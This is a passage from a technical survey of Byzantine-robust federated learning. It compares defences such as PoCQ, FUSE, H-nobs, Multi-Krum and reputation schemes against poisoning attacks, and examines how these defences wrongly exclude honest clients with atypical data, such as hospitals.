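| Random noise | 93.0% | 76.8% | 74.7% |
| Sign flipping | 91.0% | 77.2% | 67.9% |
| Fang | 7.5% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Min-Max | 5.0% | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| ALIE | 0% | 76.7% | 77.0% |

The ALIE updates had an average cosine similarity of 0.69 to the median direction, compared with 0.23 for honest updates. Raising the direction threshold would therefore tend to reject honest clients before attackers. The attacks that PoCQ missed did little damage here, even to plain averaging, although Abed and colleagues expect more damage as the share of attackers grows.

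Every exclusion in these five runs was a temporary suspension, so permanent removal on proof contributed nothing to the results. PoCQ differs from VBFL and LBFL in its test and its penalties, so the comparison cannot show how much the two tiers helped. Much of the benefit to honest clients probably comes from PoCQ's lenient test, which rejects about 1% of honest updates.

Proof was effective against other kinds of misconduct. When three, six or nine of the 20 clients voted against every update they saw, PoCQ removed all of them and no honest clients. It could do this even with nine dishonest validators because their own published numbers contradicted their votes. PoCQ also removed every client that resubmitted or copied an update exactly. However, a small alteration changes the hash. PoCQ caught only two of the four clients that altered their own old updates and none of the four that altered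 someone else's.

The worst result came from combining two attacks, with six clients voting dishonestly and four others using the Fang attack. PoCQ removed the six dishonest voters but also suspended four honest clients. This left four poisoners among ten active clients, raising their share from 20% to 40%, and accuracy fell to 67.7%.

### Two conflicting messages

*Byzantine Accountability Without Consensus* (Gillespie, 2026) relies on a single kind of proof. Its scheme also has no server, and every participant collects all the updates and applies Multi-Krum to them. A Byzantine client could send different updates to different participants so that they compute different models. To prevent this, each client signs a message containing the round number and the hash of its update with a private key that only it should hold.

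If a participant sees two signed messages from the same client for the same round with different hashes, it combines them into a proof. Anyone with the client's public key can check both signatures, without a vote or any knowledge of the client's data. Participants pass the proof on and exclude the client from every round. If the proof arrives after they have calculated an aggregate, they recalculate it without that client and all reach the same result.

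Gillespie built a prototype with ten participants, three of them Byzantine, and it passed all 16 checks. In one check, three groups that had lost contact with each other computed different aggregates, then agreed once they reconnected. The checks tested agreement between participants, not the accuracy of a trained model. The proof requires at least one honest participant to see both messages, so an attacker can delay the proof while the network is divided.

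A valid proof shows that someone used a client's key to sign conflicting messages, but not why. Gillespie acknowledges that someone who steals an honest client's key could get that client permanently excluded, and the scheme has no way to reverse the exclusion.

Accidents can produce the same evidence. The blockchain Ethereum fines operators, known as validators, for signing conflicting messages. SSV Labs' *Slashing Post Mortem September 2025* (2025) describes two incidents on one day, one affecting a single validator and the other a group of 39. The company attributed both to errors in handling keys outside its system and warned operators not to run the same validator in two places. In *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking*, Consensys, which sells validator services, attributes most such penalties to this kind of duplication. A hospital could make the same mistake by leaving a backup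 server running. If the two servers trained on different random samples, they would sign different updates for the same round. The hospital would count as Byzantine, but permanent exclusion would be harsh for a mistake it could fix in an afternoon.

One remedy is to require repeated proof. *VeilFL* (Mishra, Abidin and Preneel, 2026) describes a system that hides which client sent each update. The system records a fault if a client submits two different updates in one round, but not if it sends the same submission twice. It also records a fault if an update exceeds an announced limit on length. One committee can link a fault to earlier ones by the same client without learning who that client is. A second committee can help reveal the client's identity only after a set number of linked faults, and the federation can then decide what to do. Mishra and colleagues argue that identifying a client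 after one fault may be too severe, since an update can exceed the limit by accident.

An announced limit is also fairer to atypical honest clients than a comparison with the other updates. A client can measure its own update before sending it and shorten it if necessary, but it cannot know in advance how far the update will be from a median that depends on everyone else's.

### Graded responses

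Between ignoring an anomaly and removing a client, a server can monitor it, reduce its weight or quarantine it. Janardhan, S and colleagues (2026), in *Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, tested such a scale. Their server scores each client on compliance with policy, fairness between men and women in its model's predictions, the stability of its model's explanations and its update's distance from the median. It combines these into a quality score Q and updates the client's trust T, which starts at 0.5:

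T_new = 0.7 × T + 0.3 × Q

Each client's weight is proportional to its number of training examples times (0.05 + 0.95 × T). A client with an isolated anomaly flag is monitored and gets a lower weight. A client is quarantined, meaning it gets zero weight for that round, if it receives two consecutive flags or fails a mandatory check such as signature verification. Clients can regain trust through good behaviour.

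The first penalty is mild. Honest clients finished with an average trust of 0.74. If a client with that trust is usually a typical distance from the median, one update at the flagging threshold lowers its trust to about 0.71 and its weight by about 4%.

Janardhan and colleagues ran five simulations of each scenario with ten clients and US income data. When two clients reversed their updates and tripled them, the server flagged every malicious update and cut the attackers' average weight from 10% to 0.37%. The model reached 84.0% accuracy, compared with 84.1% under plain averaging, so the experiment does not show that the defence improved the model. Each round took 45 times as long as with plain averaging, but still less than a fifth of a second.

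Honest clients fared worse when their data were uneven. The anomaly test flagged 9.7% of their updates. In the final rounds of the five runs, the server quarantined 15 of 50 honest submissions and reduced the weight of 26 more for failing the fairness standard. Only four of the quarantines resulted from repeated anomalies, while the other 11 resulted from a mismatch in the client's evidence.

Clients report their own fairness and explanation scores, and the server recalculates them on its own validation data. It treats a difference of more than 0.0241 as falsification. This check caught all 250 reports that attackers had deliberately inflated, but it also flagged honest clients. A mismatch was therefore the result of a statistical test with a threshold, not proof of falsification, and permanently removing clients because of it would have excluded honest participants.

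Rounding can cause similar trouble in checks that appear exact. Computers that add the same numbers in different orders may get slightly different results. In one of Gillespie's tests, this changed 39 of 45 distances between updates. The scheme uses whole-number arithmetic to avoid the problem. PoCQ's comparison of recalculated and published lengths would need a similar precaution.

### Poisoning that leaves no proof

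An attacker can avoid all of these proofs by sending everyone the same harmful update, as long as it is original and correctly signed. Haeberlen and colleagues illustrated the general difficulty with the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its messages break no rule, and showing that the report is false requires other evidence, such as readings from nearby stations. In federated learning, the comparable evidence is the other clients' updates, but honest updates may also differ because clients have different data.

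*OPFL* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) extended proof to the training itself. Each client commits to its training data and its update before learning which steps a committee will audit. The committee repeats the selected steps using cryptography that keeps the data hidden, and a client that fails loses a deposit. If the committee audits 1% of steps, a client that cheats in 100 rounds has a 63% chance of getting caught.

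When the committee audited every step tested, the system stopped all the attacks Su and colleagues tried and rejected no honest steps. But the repeated calculation never matches the original exactly, so this method also needs a tolerance. When they set the tolerance from only 20 trial steps, the audit rejected 32.4% of honest steps in one test on longer texts, but it rejected none when they used 100 trial steps.

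Even a perfect audit shows only that the client trained as instructed on the data it committed to. It detects a client that changes its labels after committing to them, but Su and colleagues acknowledge that a client passes if it commits to false labels from the start and then trains correctly.

The reversible tier must therefore provide most of the defence against poisoned data, and it has the same difficulty as any other statistical test. In the six-client example with the subtle attack, the attacker sends 1.0, which is 0.83 times the median of the others (1.2). E sends 2.2, which is 2.2 times the median of the others (1.0). Both clients pass if we apply PoCQ's length limits to this single parameter. Lowering the upper limit from 2.5 to 2 would reject E and still accept the attacker.

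If the same updates recurred every round, PoCQ would first suspend E after round 8. E would return in round 14, have its updates rejected three more times, and then be suspended for ten rounds and later for 20. Over 50 rounds, PoCQ would suspend E for 35 and reject its updates in the other 15. No one would have proved anything against E or permanently removed it, but the model would have learned nothing from its data.

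## Whom do single-round tests exclude?

Client E in the worked examples is invented and has one unusual number. Real honest clients differ from the rest for many reasons, and two audits from late 2026 measured which of them lose influence or have their updates rejected. The results are relevant to all four approaches, because a server that keeps a record or waits for proof usually still starts with a test on the current round.

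### Earlier evidence of bias against rare data

*Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?* (Rance and Svoboda, 2025) includes a very small demonstration. Each training example had two yes-or-no features, and the correct answer was yes if at least one was present. Five clients held only examples with the first feature, and a sixth held only examples with the second. No client was an attacker, but Krum and the trimmed mean both treated the sixth as malicious, and the model's accuracy on that client's data fell from 100% to 50%. Accuracy on all clients' data combined was still 92%, so that figure alone would have made the loss look minor.

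The effect was much smaller on real data. On US census records, the gap in accuracy between common and uncommon groups grew by about 0.5 percentage points under Krum and 2 under the trimmed mean. But on CIFAR-10, Krum ranked some honest clients below others in round after round, even though the data were divided at random. This suggests that its errors tend to fall on the same clients.

Giving up the defence would not make the model fair either, since an attacker can target fairness directly. Rance and Svoboda designed an attack that raises accuracy on two classes of CIFAR-10 and lowers it on the others. The attack widened the accuracy gap between the two groups of classes by 85 points when the server used plain averaging and by 6 points when it used Krum.

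They acknowledge that Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues made a similar point in *Attack of the Tails* (2020), though only about a backdoor attack. Malkani cites Touat and Bouchenak (2023) for observing early on that robust rules can produce demographic unfairness on tabular data.

### Which hospitals lose influence

Malkani's audit, from November 2026, covers the four heart-disease hospitals described earlier, breast-cancer patients from six regions and skin-lesion images from six centres. Malkani tested plain averaging, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, centred clipping, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan, with equal weights and with weights by number of patients. Over 54,214 training runs, every institution and every pair of institutions took a turn as the attacker. None of the federations was large enough for Bulyan, and the heart-disease federation was also too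 small for Krum and Multi-Krum.

The audit measures relative influence, which is an institution's actual share of the aggregate divided by its nominal share. A value of 1 means the two shares are equal. The table shows the institution with the least influence when every institution is honest and has equal weight, but the server guards against one attacker.

| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
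|---|---|---|---|
| Median | Switzerland, 0.49 | South, 0.64 | Centre 0, 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | Switzerland, 0.49 | South, 0.80 | Centre 0, 0.63 |
| Geometric median | Switzerland, 0.66 | West, 0.40 | Centre 0, 0.43 |
| Centred clipping | Switzerland, 0.64 | West, 0.87 | Centre 0, 0.83 |
| Multi-Krum | – | West, 0.58 | Centre 3, 0.00 |
| Krum | – | South, 0.00 | Centre 0, 0.00 |

Switzerland, West, South and centre 0 all sent updates far from the aggregate, but they differ in size. Switzerland is the smallest of the heart-disease hospitals, which fits the common expectation that robust rules penalise small participants. However, West and South are the second and third largest of the six breast-cancer regions, and centre 0 holds more than half of all the skin images. Under the first four rules in the table, the rank correlation between distance from the aggregate and influence was between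 −0.49 and −1.00 on every dataset. The correlation between size and influence was positive for the heart-disease hospitals but negative for the other two federations.

Some small institutions even benefit. On the skin data, the median and the geometric median gave the smallest centre about 1.6 times its nominal share, and under the geometric median its accuracy rose from 76.6% to 91.3%. Across the whole federation, however, balanced accuracy, which counts every type of lesion equally, fell from 49.6% under plain averaging to 44.2%. Centred clipping barely lowered it (49.4%), which is consistent with its mild reduction of centre 0's weight.

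Multi-Krum is the clearest case of repeated exclusion. It keeps five of the six updates in each round, and on the skin data it always dropped centre 3's. This centre is honest and holds 1,807 training images, almost a tenth of the total. On the breast-cancer data, the exclusions were more evenly spread. A kept update counts for a fifth of the aggregate instead of a sixth, so West's influence of 0.58 implies that Multi-Krum kept its update in about half of the rounds.

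Krum applies only one update per round. In about three-quarters of rounds it selected the update from Canada, although Canada has only 40 training patients. The resulting model ranked 69% of comparable patient pairs correctly by survival, compared with 82% under plain averaging.

The correlations come from only four or six institutions per dataset, so their exact values mean little. The models were also simple. For the skin images, Malkani trained only a final layer on top of a fixed image-recognition network, and a fully trained network might produce a different pattern of distances. The finding that the discounted institution changes from one task to the next is more reliable, because one counterexample is enough to refute the idea that small clients are always the ones discounted.

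### When one hospital controls the model

When a rule discounts the largest centre, one natural remedy is to weight centres by number of patients. This improved plain averaging by 5.2 points on the skin data, but combined with a median, it can let one institution determine the whole model.

To find a weighted median, the server sorts the values for a parameter and adds up their weights in order until the total passes half. Centre 0 has 53.4% of the weight, so the values below its own can have at most 46.6%, as can the values above it. The weighted median is therefore always centre 0's value. The geometric median is also always centre 0's update, because each update pulls the result towards itself in proportion to its weight, and the other five together have less weight than centre 0.

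Centre 0's relative influence therefore rose to 1.87 (100% divided by 53.4%), and the other centres had almost none. Switching from weighted averaging to the weighted median cut centre 1's accuracy from 74.3% to 43.1% and centre 4's from 48.8% to 33.5%. The five smaller centres gained at most 0.7 points from taking part in the federation.

When centre 0 turned malicious, the server using the weighted median adopted its update in full, and accuracy fell to about 12%, roughly what random guessing achieves with eight types of lesion. Weighted centred clipping did not give centre 0 complete control in clean training, but it also broke down when centre 0 attacked. Malkani recommends that servers first choose or trim updates without regard to patient numbers, then apply the weights only to the updates that remain. Under a trimmed mean of this kind, an attack by centre 0 lowered accuracy by 3.0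 points. All of this assumes that hospitals report their patient numbers truthfully. An attacker could gain a majority of the weight by exaggerating its number.

### Lost data and attack damage

When a large hospital attacks, the model gets worse both because it receives harmful updates and because it no longer receives the hospital's honest ones. Most experiments report only the combined effect. Malkani separated the two by training each federation a third time, without the hospital. The difference between full honest training and this control is the effect of losing the hospital's data, and the difference between the control and the attacked run is the damage from the attack. The absent hospital still drew its random batches without using them, so the other hospitals trained on the same examples in the same order in nearly all of the runs.

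The table gives the points of accuracy lost when the attacker is Cleveland (the largest heart-disease hospital) or centre 0. It omits the ALIE attack because Malkani's version included the attacker's own honest update in the average it imitated, which restored some of the influence of the attacker's missing data.

| Rule | Cleveland: missing data | Cleveland: attack | Centre 0: missing data | Centre 0: attack |
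|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, equal weights | 8.2 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Average, weighted by size | 1.9 | 15.7 | 15.9 | 17.6 |
| Median, equal weights | 19.1 | −0.3 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Geometric median, equal weights | 15.0 | 1.4 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| Centred clipping, equal weights | 19.0 | 1.2 | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Median, weighted by size | 4.5 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 25.1 |

When Cleveland attacked, the equal-weight median lost almost 19 points, all from doing without Cleveland's data. The attack itself did no measurable harm, though without the control the loss would have looked like a failure of the median. When Hungary attacked instead, the three robust rules with equal weights lost 15.0 to 18.5 points to missing data and at most 2.6 to the attack. In the breast-cancer federation, most of the damage came from the attack and missing data accounted for 1.8 to 6.2 points, since the largest region holds only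 28.6% of the training patients.

"Missing data" is a slightly misleading name for the first component. Leaving out Cleveland caused a loss of 1.9 points under weighted averaging and 19.1 points under the equal-weight median, although the same patients were missing in both cases. Much of the larger loss must therefore come from how the median behaves with only three hospitals left.

The controls also measure the harm from false identification, because a federation that permanently excludes an honest hospital is in the same position as the control. In that case, the first and third columns show what the remaining hospitals lose. The excluded hospital can lose more. Hungary lost up to 34.4 points on its own patients by staying out, and one of the skin centres lost up to 42.0.

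Whether robust rules do more good than harm varies by federation. Averaged over attacks and attackers, plain averaging with equal weights lost 8.8 points on the breast-cancer data and 9.4 on the skin data, and the robust rules cut these losses to between 1.5 and 5.5. On the heart-disease data, plain averaging lost 6.6 points, while the robust rules with equal weights lost 6.0 to 8.4. The robust rules also did worse there under a subtle version of ALIE (z = 1). The worst-served honest hospital was unharmed under plain averaging but lost 9.5 points under the median.

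A different problem is that Multi-Krum rejects one update per round even when no centre is attacking. On the skin data, its accuracy was 2.0 points higher with centre 0 attacking than with centre 0 absent, because the rule rejected the attacker's update instead of centre 3's.

### When fairness itself makes updates look suspicious

The hospitals in Malkani's audit stood out because of their data. A federation can also deliberately make honest clients stand out, as in q-fair learning, the fairness method that Sun and colleagues studied. If F is the model's error (loss) on a client's data, the client minimises F^(q+1)/(q+1) instead of F, which multiplies its update by F^q. With q = 0, nothing changes. With q = 1, the multiplier for a client whose error is 2.0 is four times that for a client whose error is 0.5.

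Zhou, Xu and colleagues, in *H-nobs* (2023), combined this objective with a simple test of size. The server sorts the updates by length, discards a fixed share β of the longest and averages the rest. As long as β is at least the true Byzantine share α, an attacker that survives the test cannot have sent anything longer than the longest honest update. Zhou and colleagues proved that the distance between the result and the average that fully honest clients would produce is then at most

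2α/(1 − β) × (length of that average) + (largest distance of any honest update from it)

Unlike the proofs for Krum and the median, this proof does not require clients to have similar data. But the second term of the bound grows with heterogeneity, so the guarantee is weak when clients' data differ greatly. The bound also does not limit how often the server drops the same honest client.

Zhou and colleagues recognised that their test might discard the updates that the fairness objective enlarges, and they measured the effect. They divided a collection of emails among 20 clients, none of them attackers. Eight clients had only spam and twelve had none. Discarding the longest 20% of updates raised the variance of accuracy across clients from 269 to 331 with q = 1, and from 156 to 243 with q = 2. With q = 0, screening happened to reduce the variance, from 480 to 396. Average accuracy hardly fell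 in all three cases, so the wider gaps at q = 1 and q = 2 could not be detected from the average alone.

### FUSE's two tests

Sun and colleagues designed FUSE, published in October 2026, to distinguish the two kinds of large update. The server needs a small trusted set of labelled examples, 20 per class in most of the experiments. It uses them to calculate one direction for each class, which is the update that would reduce the model's error on that class. If clients differ only in how much of each class they hold, an honest update should be close to a mixture of these directions with no negative weights. The weights add up to one, or to F^q if fairness scaling is used.

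In each round, the server finds the mixture that best fits each update and applies two tests:

1. It compares the client's total weight with the median client's and rejects the update if the total is more than 2.5 times as large.
2. It calculates the share of the update's squared length that the best mixture leaves unexplained. It rejects the updates with the largest unexplained shares until the total number of rejections reaches the declared number of attackers.

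As an invented example with q = 1, suppose the directions for two classes are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the model's error is 0.5 on the first class and 2.0 on the second. Client 3 holds only the second class. The attacker sends the negative of the honest average.

| Client | Share of each class | Update | Length | Total weight | Unexplained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50%, 50% | (0.63, 0.63) | 0.88 | 1.25 | 0 |
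| 2 | 80%, 20% | (0.64, 0.16) | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 3 (atypical) | 0%, 100% | (0, 2.00) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Attacker | – | (−0.42, −0.93) | 1.02 | 0 | 1 |

If the server rejects one update by length, it rejects client 3's. The average of the rest is (0.28, −0.05), so the model gets slightly worse on the class it already handles badly. FUSE's first test sets the limit at 2.5 times the median total of 1.03, or 2.56, and client 3 passes. The second test then removes the attacker.

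The mixture model covers label skew but not domain skew. When Sun and colleagues gave clients' photographs different colours, rotations or corruptions, FUSE still rejected only 1.4% to 2.0% of honest updates. How well it tolerates more severe domain skew, such as images from a hospital with a very different scanner, is unknown.

### What the FUSE audit found

Sun and colleagues compared FUSE with H-nobs and with BOBA, an earlier defence that also looks for mixtures of classes but requires the weights to add up to one. Each round included ten honest clients and four attackers, and the seven attacks were tested in separate runs. Two of the four datasets have not been mentioned yet. EMNIST contains handwritten letters and digits, and AGNews contains news articles on four topics. The table breaks down the rejection rates given earlier by dataset, as percentages over the first 300 rounds. In the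 table, "honest" refers only to the fifth of honest submissions with the highest error.

| Data | H-nobs: honest | H-nobs: Byzantine | BOBA: honest | BOBA: Byzantine | FUSE: honest | FUSE: Byzantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.0 | 63.3 | 0.3 | 27.1 | 0.2 | 98.7 |
| MNIST | 35.7 | 61.1 | 5.6 | 36.8 | 1.7 | 96.1 |
| EMNIST | 24.0 | 66.1 | 0.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 | 99.8 |
| AGNews | 22.2 | 68.6 | 0.0 | 29.7 | 9.7 | 85.7 |

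Under the attack it handled worst, H-nobs rejected 70% to 92% of the high-error honest submissions, and on every dataset it detected no attackers under at least one attack. For example, an attacker who submits the reversed average of the honest updates can easily pass a test of length, because the updates partly cancel when averaged, which makes the result shorter.

FUSE was also more accurate. Under the most damaging attack on CIFAR-10, it reached 73.9% accuracy, compared with 43.8% for the best of the other methods. On MNIST, its lead was only 3.9 points.

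The exception is AGNews under ALIE, where FUSE caught none of the attackers in 300 rounds and rejected 68% of the high-error honest submissions. The server always rejects four updates, so all the rejected updates came from honest clients. This attack accounts for nearly all of the 9.7% in the table, which is one seventh of 68%. ALIE reduced the model's accuracy on this dataset by only 3.7 points, so the defence's mistakes may have harmed the atypical clients more than the attack did.

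The audit also has some evidence on exclusion fairness. Sun and colleagues divided the honest clients by error and counted rejections in each group over all of training, with one run per attack.

| Data | Half with the lowest error | Next 30% | Fifth with the highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.2% | 1.4% | 3.5% |
| MNIST | 4.7% | 5.2% | 5.7% |
| EMNIST | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.1% |
| AGNews | 5.5% | 6.0% | 11.2% |

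Clients with high error were barely more likely than clients with low error to have their updates rejected on the three image datasets, but twice as likely on AGNews. However, high error is only one way a client can be atypical, and the figures do not show whether the same few clients accounted for the rejections in each group.

### The price of a fixed number of rejections

Like Multi-Krum, FUSE rejects a set number of updates, so declaring too many attackers reduces honest clients' influence. The single run described earlier showed this, and tests on all three image datasets gave similar results. With four attackers declared and none present, the server rejected four of the ten honest updates in every round, and the fifth of clients with the highest error kept only 53% to 79% of the influence that the fairness objective gives them. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on CIFAR-10 and barely changed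 or rose slightly on the other two datasets.

Declaring too few attackers can reduce accuracy under attack. On MNIST with four attackers, accuracy under the worst attack fell from 92.4% to 81.9% when the declared number was two.

Sun and colleagues also tried a flexible threshold, which rejects an update only if its score is far above the median. In training without attackers, this cut false identifications from 40% to between 2.8% and 5.7%. But with attackers present, the detection rate fell from 88.0–96.5% to 70.7–78.7%.

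The other drawback is the need for trusted examples. Increasing the set from five to 50 examples per class reduced false identifications on CIFAR-10 from 3.2% to 0.9%, and the experiments assume that every trusted label is correct. Such a set is easy to collect for photographs of cats and lorries, but a consortium of hospitals may have to persuade patients or institutions to share the kind of records that federated learning is supposed to keep local.

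### Rare data and wrong labels

H-nobs mistakes clients with high error for attackers because their updates are long. Defences that measure error directly face a similar problem. *FedPCA* (Wu, Yan et al., 2025) studies federations in which some clients have rare data and others have wrong labels, whether through careless annotation or malice. The model performs badly on both groups at first, because it has seen too little of the rare data and because its correct answers on the mislabelled data count as mistakes. The two groups' errors can overlap completely, which produces the conflict between fairness and robustness that motivated Ditto.

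Their solution adds a signal that does not use the client's labels. Each client groups its examples by the model's predictions and measures how far apart the groups lie in the model's internal representation. If the data are rare, the model has difficulty separating the classes, so the groups lie close together. If only the labels are wrong, the model separates the classes well but still has a high error. The server looks for clients whose error is too high given how well the model appears to separate their classes.

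Wu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients. A tenth of the clients had rare data, simulated with visual noise, and a fifth had entirely wrong labels. They measured accuracy separately on normal and noisy images and reported the lower of the two. FedPCA reached 80.0%, compared with 64.0% for plain averaging and 74.6% for H-nobs, even though they gave H-nobs the true number of mislabelled clients. On skin-lesion images, FedPCA reached 54.4%, compared with 48.0% for the best alternative.

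These results show that a second signal can distinguish some cases that look identical on the first. They do not extend to clients that lie, because each client calculates and reports both signals itself. FedPCA also smooths its decisions over several rounds, which may explain part of its success.

### How far a better test can go

An attacker that knows the test can try to send updates that pass it. Sun and colleagues simulated attackers that send mixtures of the trusted directions with plausible total weights. FUSE cannot distinguish these mixtures from honest updates. Final accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 65.6%, compared with 82.4% without an attack.

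On image data, FUSE examines only the model's final layer, so in a second attack, the attackers sent honest values for that layer and reversed, enlarged values for the rest. Training collapsed. On MNIST, FUSE rejected 29% of the attackers' updates and 28% of the honest ones. Rejecting four of the fourteen updates at random would have removed 29% of each group on average.

The server could instead judge updates by their effects. Rance and Svoboda tried a test that rejects a client if its update makes the next model less fair across chosen groups. It stopped their own fairness attack on CIFAR-10 almost completely. But in another small constructed task, it rejected the only client that held one of the four possible kinds of example, and accuracy on that client's data fell from 100% to 75%. The client's update would have made the model fairer in the end, but the test rejected it because it made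 the model less fair in the first round.

No test that relies on the updates alone can always tell an honest client from an attacker. Rance and Svoboda's first example has five clients whose data always include the first feature and one whose data always include the second. Suppose that the correct answer depended only on the first feature. The five clients would send the same updates, since the answer to all their examples would still be yes. An attacker that wanted the model to answer yes to the second feature as well could send exactly what the honest sixth client sent. The server would receive the same six updates in both situations, as in the ten-client example from the section on single-round rules, so no test of the updates could accept the honest client and reject the attacker.

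One trusted example with only the second feature would settle the question. This is why FUSE can do so much better than H-nobs, and why its success may be hardest to repeat for the clients that need it most. Better single-round tests can protect honest clients whose differences the server can already explain. A hospital with a disease that appears in no one's trusted set would still look like an attacker, even though its data might be the federation's only chance to learn about that disease.

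## Does a longer record correct false identifications or repeat them?

A server that cannot tell a hospital that treats a rare disease from an attacker in one round may be able to do so after more rounds, depending on why the test flagged the hospital. Waiting helps if the hospital's latest sample of patients happened to be odd, because the next sample will probably look normal, but not if the hospital treats patients whom no other hospital sees, because the next sample will look just as odd.

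Younesi and colleagues argue for reputations that can recover, because fixed judgments may permanently exclude honest clients that have temporary network trouble or unique data. But unique data, unlike network trouble, persist, so a client with such data may never have the run of normal rounds that would restore its reputation.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

The invented flag rates from earlier (10% for a typical honest client, 60% for an atypical one and 80% for an attacker) show the difference. Suppose that the server permanently excludes any client flagged in more than half of 20 rounds, and that flags are independent across rounds. If q is a client's flag rate, its chance of exclusion is

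Σ C(20, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(20 − k), summed over k from 11 to 20

where C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of 20. The table also gives the results for longer records and for a milder atypical client with a flag rate of 40%.

| Client | 1 round | 20 rounds | 50 rounds | 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical honest (10%) | 10% | 0.00007% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Mildly atypical honest (40%) | 40% | 13% | 6% | 2% |
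| Atypical honest (60%) | 60% | 76% | 90% | 97% |
| Attacker (80%) | 80% | 99.7% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

A longer record protects typical clients, as its advocates say, reducing their chance of exclusion to below one in a million. It also protects mildly atypical clients. But a longer record only makes the server more certain of each client's flag rate, so any client flagged more than half the time will eventually be excluded, whether it is honest or not.

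The pooled false identification rate does not show this. In the earlier federation, where 10 of the 90 honest clients were atypical, a single round wrongly flagged 16% of the honest clients. After 20 rounds, the server excludes an average of 7.6 honest clients, or 8%, and practically all of them are atypical. The overall error rate has halved, but the risk to atypical clients has risen. The penalty is also heavier, because the server never uses a client's data after permanently excluding it, whereas a server that only dropped flagged updates would still use an atypical client's data in 40% of rounds.

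A higher threshold could separate the two groups. If the server excluded only clients flagged in more than 70% of 100 rounds, it would remove 98.9% of attackers and 1.5% of the clients with a 60% flag rate. A record can therefore distinguish attackers from atypical clients if attackers are flagged more often and the server knows where to set the threshold, but neither condition is safe to assume. Against ALIE on news articles, for example, FUSE rejected most of the high-error honest submissions and none of the attackers'. At those rates, any threshold low enough to exclude the attackers would also exclude those honest clients.

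Some systems count flags without dividing by the number of rounds, so flags build up against typical clients too. *AntiFLipper* (2025) describes a defence that removes a client once its trust score has been low in a set number of rounds. The paper proves that any client whose trust stays low will be removed, but notes that this does not show every removed client is malicious. If the limit were five rounds and the counter never fell, a client with a 10% flag rate would have a 57% chance of removal within 50 rounds and a 98% chance within 100.

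The independence assumption is also optimistic. Rance and Svoboda's results with Krum suggest that a federation may have clients with persistently high flag rates even if no one would call their data unusual.

### What stored updates can add

If a record contains only verdicts, two clients that are each flagged 60% of the time look the same, even if one reverses its updates and the other is a clinic with unusual patients. Recording the updates themselves allows further tests that might tell the two apart.

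The simplest way to use such a record is to average it. *Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* (2022) describes a server that keeps a moving average of each client's recent gradients, which removes the randomness of single rounds. The server also keeps a sum of all the client's gradients, which shows where the client has been pushing the model. These histories correct false identifications caused by chance, but persistent ones recur if the server applies the same test as before.

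Suppose that each client's deviation from the others varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and that the test flags deviations larger than 1.64 in either direction. The test flags a client with no persistent deviation in 10% of rounds, and a client whose data add a constant 1.9 in 60%. Averaging 20 updates reduces the standard deviation of the random part to 0.22, so the test almost never flags the first client. The constant 1.9 remains, so the second client's chance of a flag rises to about 87%.

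The benefit of a longer record has to come from a different test, such as FLDetector's comparison of a client with its own past. *STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) combines this with a comparison between clients. Its server keeps a moving average of each client's updates and measures the cosine similarity between that average and the client's latest update. An atypical client that sends much the same update every round scores close to 1, however far its updates are from those of other clients. An attacker that alternates between honest and poisoned updates scores lower, and the attackers in the paper's experiments poisoned their data only every third round. An attacker that poisoned every round in the same way would look as consistent as the atypical client.

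The paper gives two rules for combining the two comparisons, and the choice between them greatly affects how often the server removes honest clients. In the text, the server removes updates that both comparisons identify as malicious, while in the published algorithm it removes any client that fails either comparison. If each comparison independently flagged an honest client in 10% of rounds, the server would remove that client in 1% of rounds under the first rule and 19% under the second.

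Storing the updates themselves, rather than only the verdicts on them, also lets the server retest a hospital's old updates if it later obtains trusted examples of a rare disease.

### Reputation that copies its filter

*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* (Bouchiha and Blanc, August 2026) makes the link between verdicts and reputation unusually explicit. It presents R2CFL, a system for open marketplaces where people post training tasks and clients compete for them. Reputation affects which clients are chosen for later tasks, so a falsely identified client can lose future work as well as influence on the current model.

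In each round, the server goes through four steps:

1. It replaces every update with a weighted average of that update and its k nearest neighbours. The weights start out equal and gradually shift towards clients with higher reputations.
2. It applies Multi-Krum to these averages and accepts the clients it selects, 13 out of 20 in most of the experiments.
3. It gives each client a score C, which combines the verdict (1 if accepted, 0 if rejected) with a measure of how close the client's update is to the others.
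4. It updates the client's reputation L, which starts at 0.5, as L_new = β × L + (1 − β) × C. The base value of β is 0.95.

At the end of a task, the server uses L to update the client's longer-term reputation. It gives the past less weight if L is below the average reputation, so a client's reputation can fall faster than it rises.

If the score used only verdicts and the test rejected a client at a constant rate q, the client's average reputation would settle at L = 1 − q, the solution to L = β × L + (1 − β) × (1 − q). Bouchiha and Blanc likewise describe reputation as an estimate of how likely the filter is to accept a client. With the invented rates, reputation settles around 0.9 for a typical honest client, 0.4 for an atypical one and 0.2 for an attacker. A longer memory reduces the fluctuation around these values but does not change the values themselves.

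A simulation shows the same dependence across several filters. Bouchiha and Blanc first measured how often each filter rejected honest and malicious updates in real training with 20 clients, six of them malicious. They then drew random verdicts at those rates and calculated the resulting reputations. The table gives their results for a backdoor attack on a model trained on clothing images, which were divided unevenly among the clients. R2-NNM is R2CFL's own filter, and the other four filters not mentioned earlier are existing defences.

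| Filter | Honest updates rejected | Malicious updates rejected | Honest clients' reputation | Attackers' reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSight | 0% | 0% | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| R2-NNM | 25.5% | 96.2% | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Multi-Krum | 25.6% | 96.0% | 0.80 | 0.09 |
| AutoDFL | 28.7% | 49.2% | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| FLAME | 41.4% | 96.3% | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| SSMTD | 46.9% | 96.8% | 0.65 | 0.09 |

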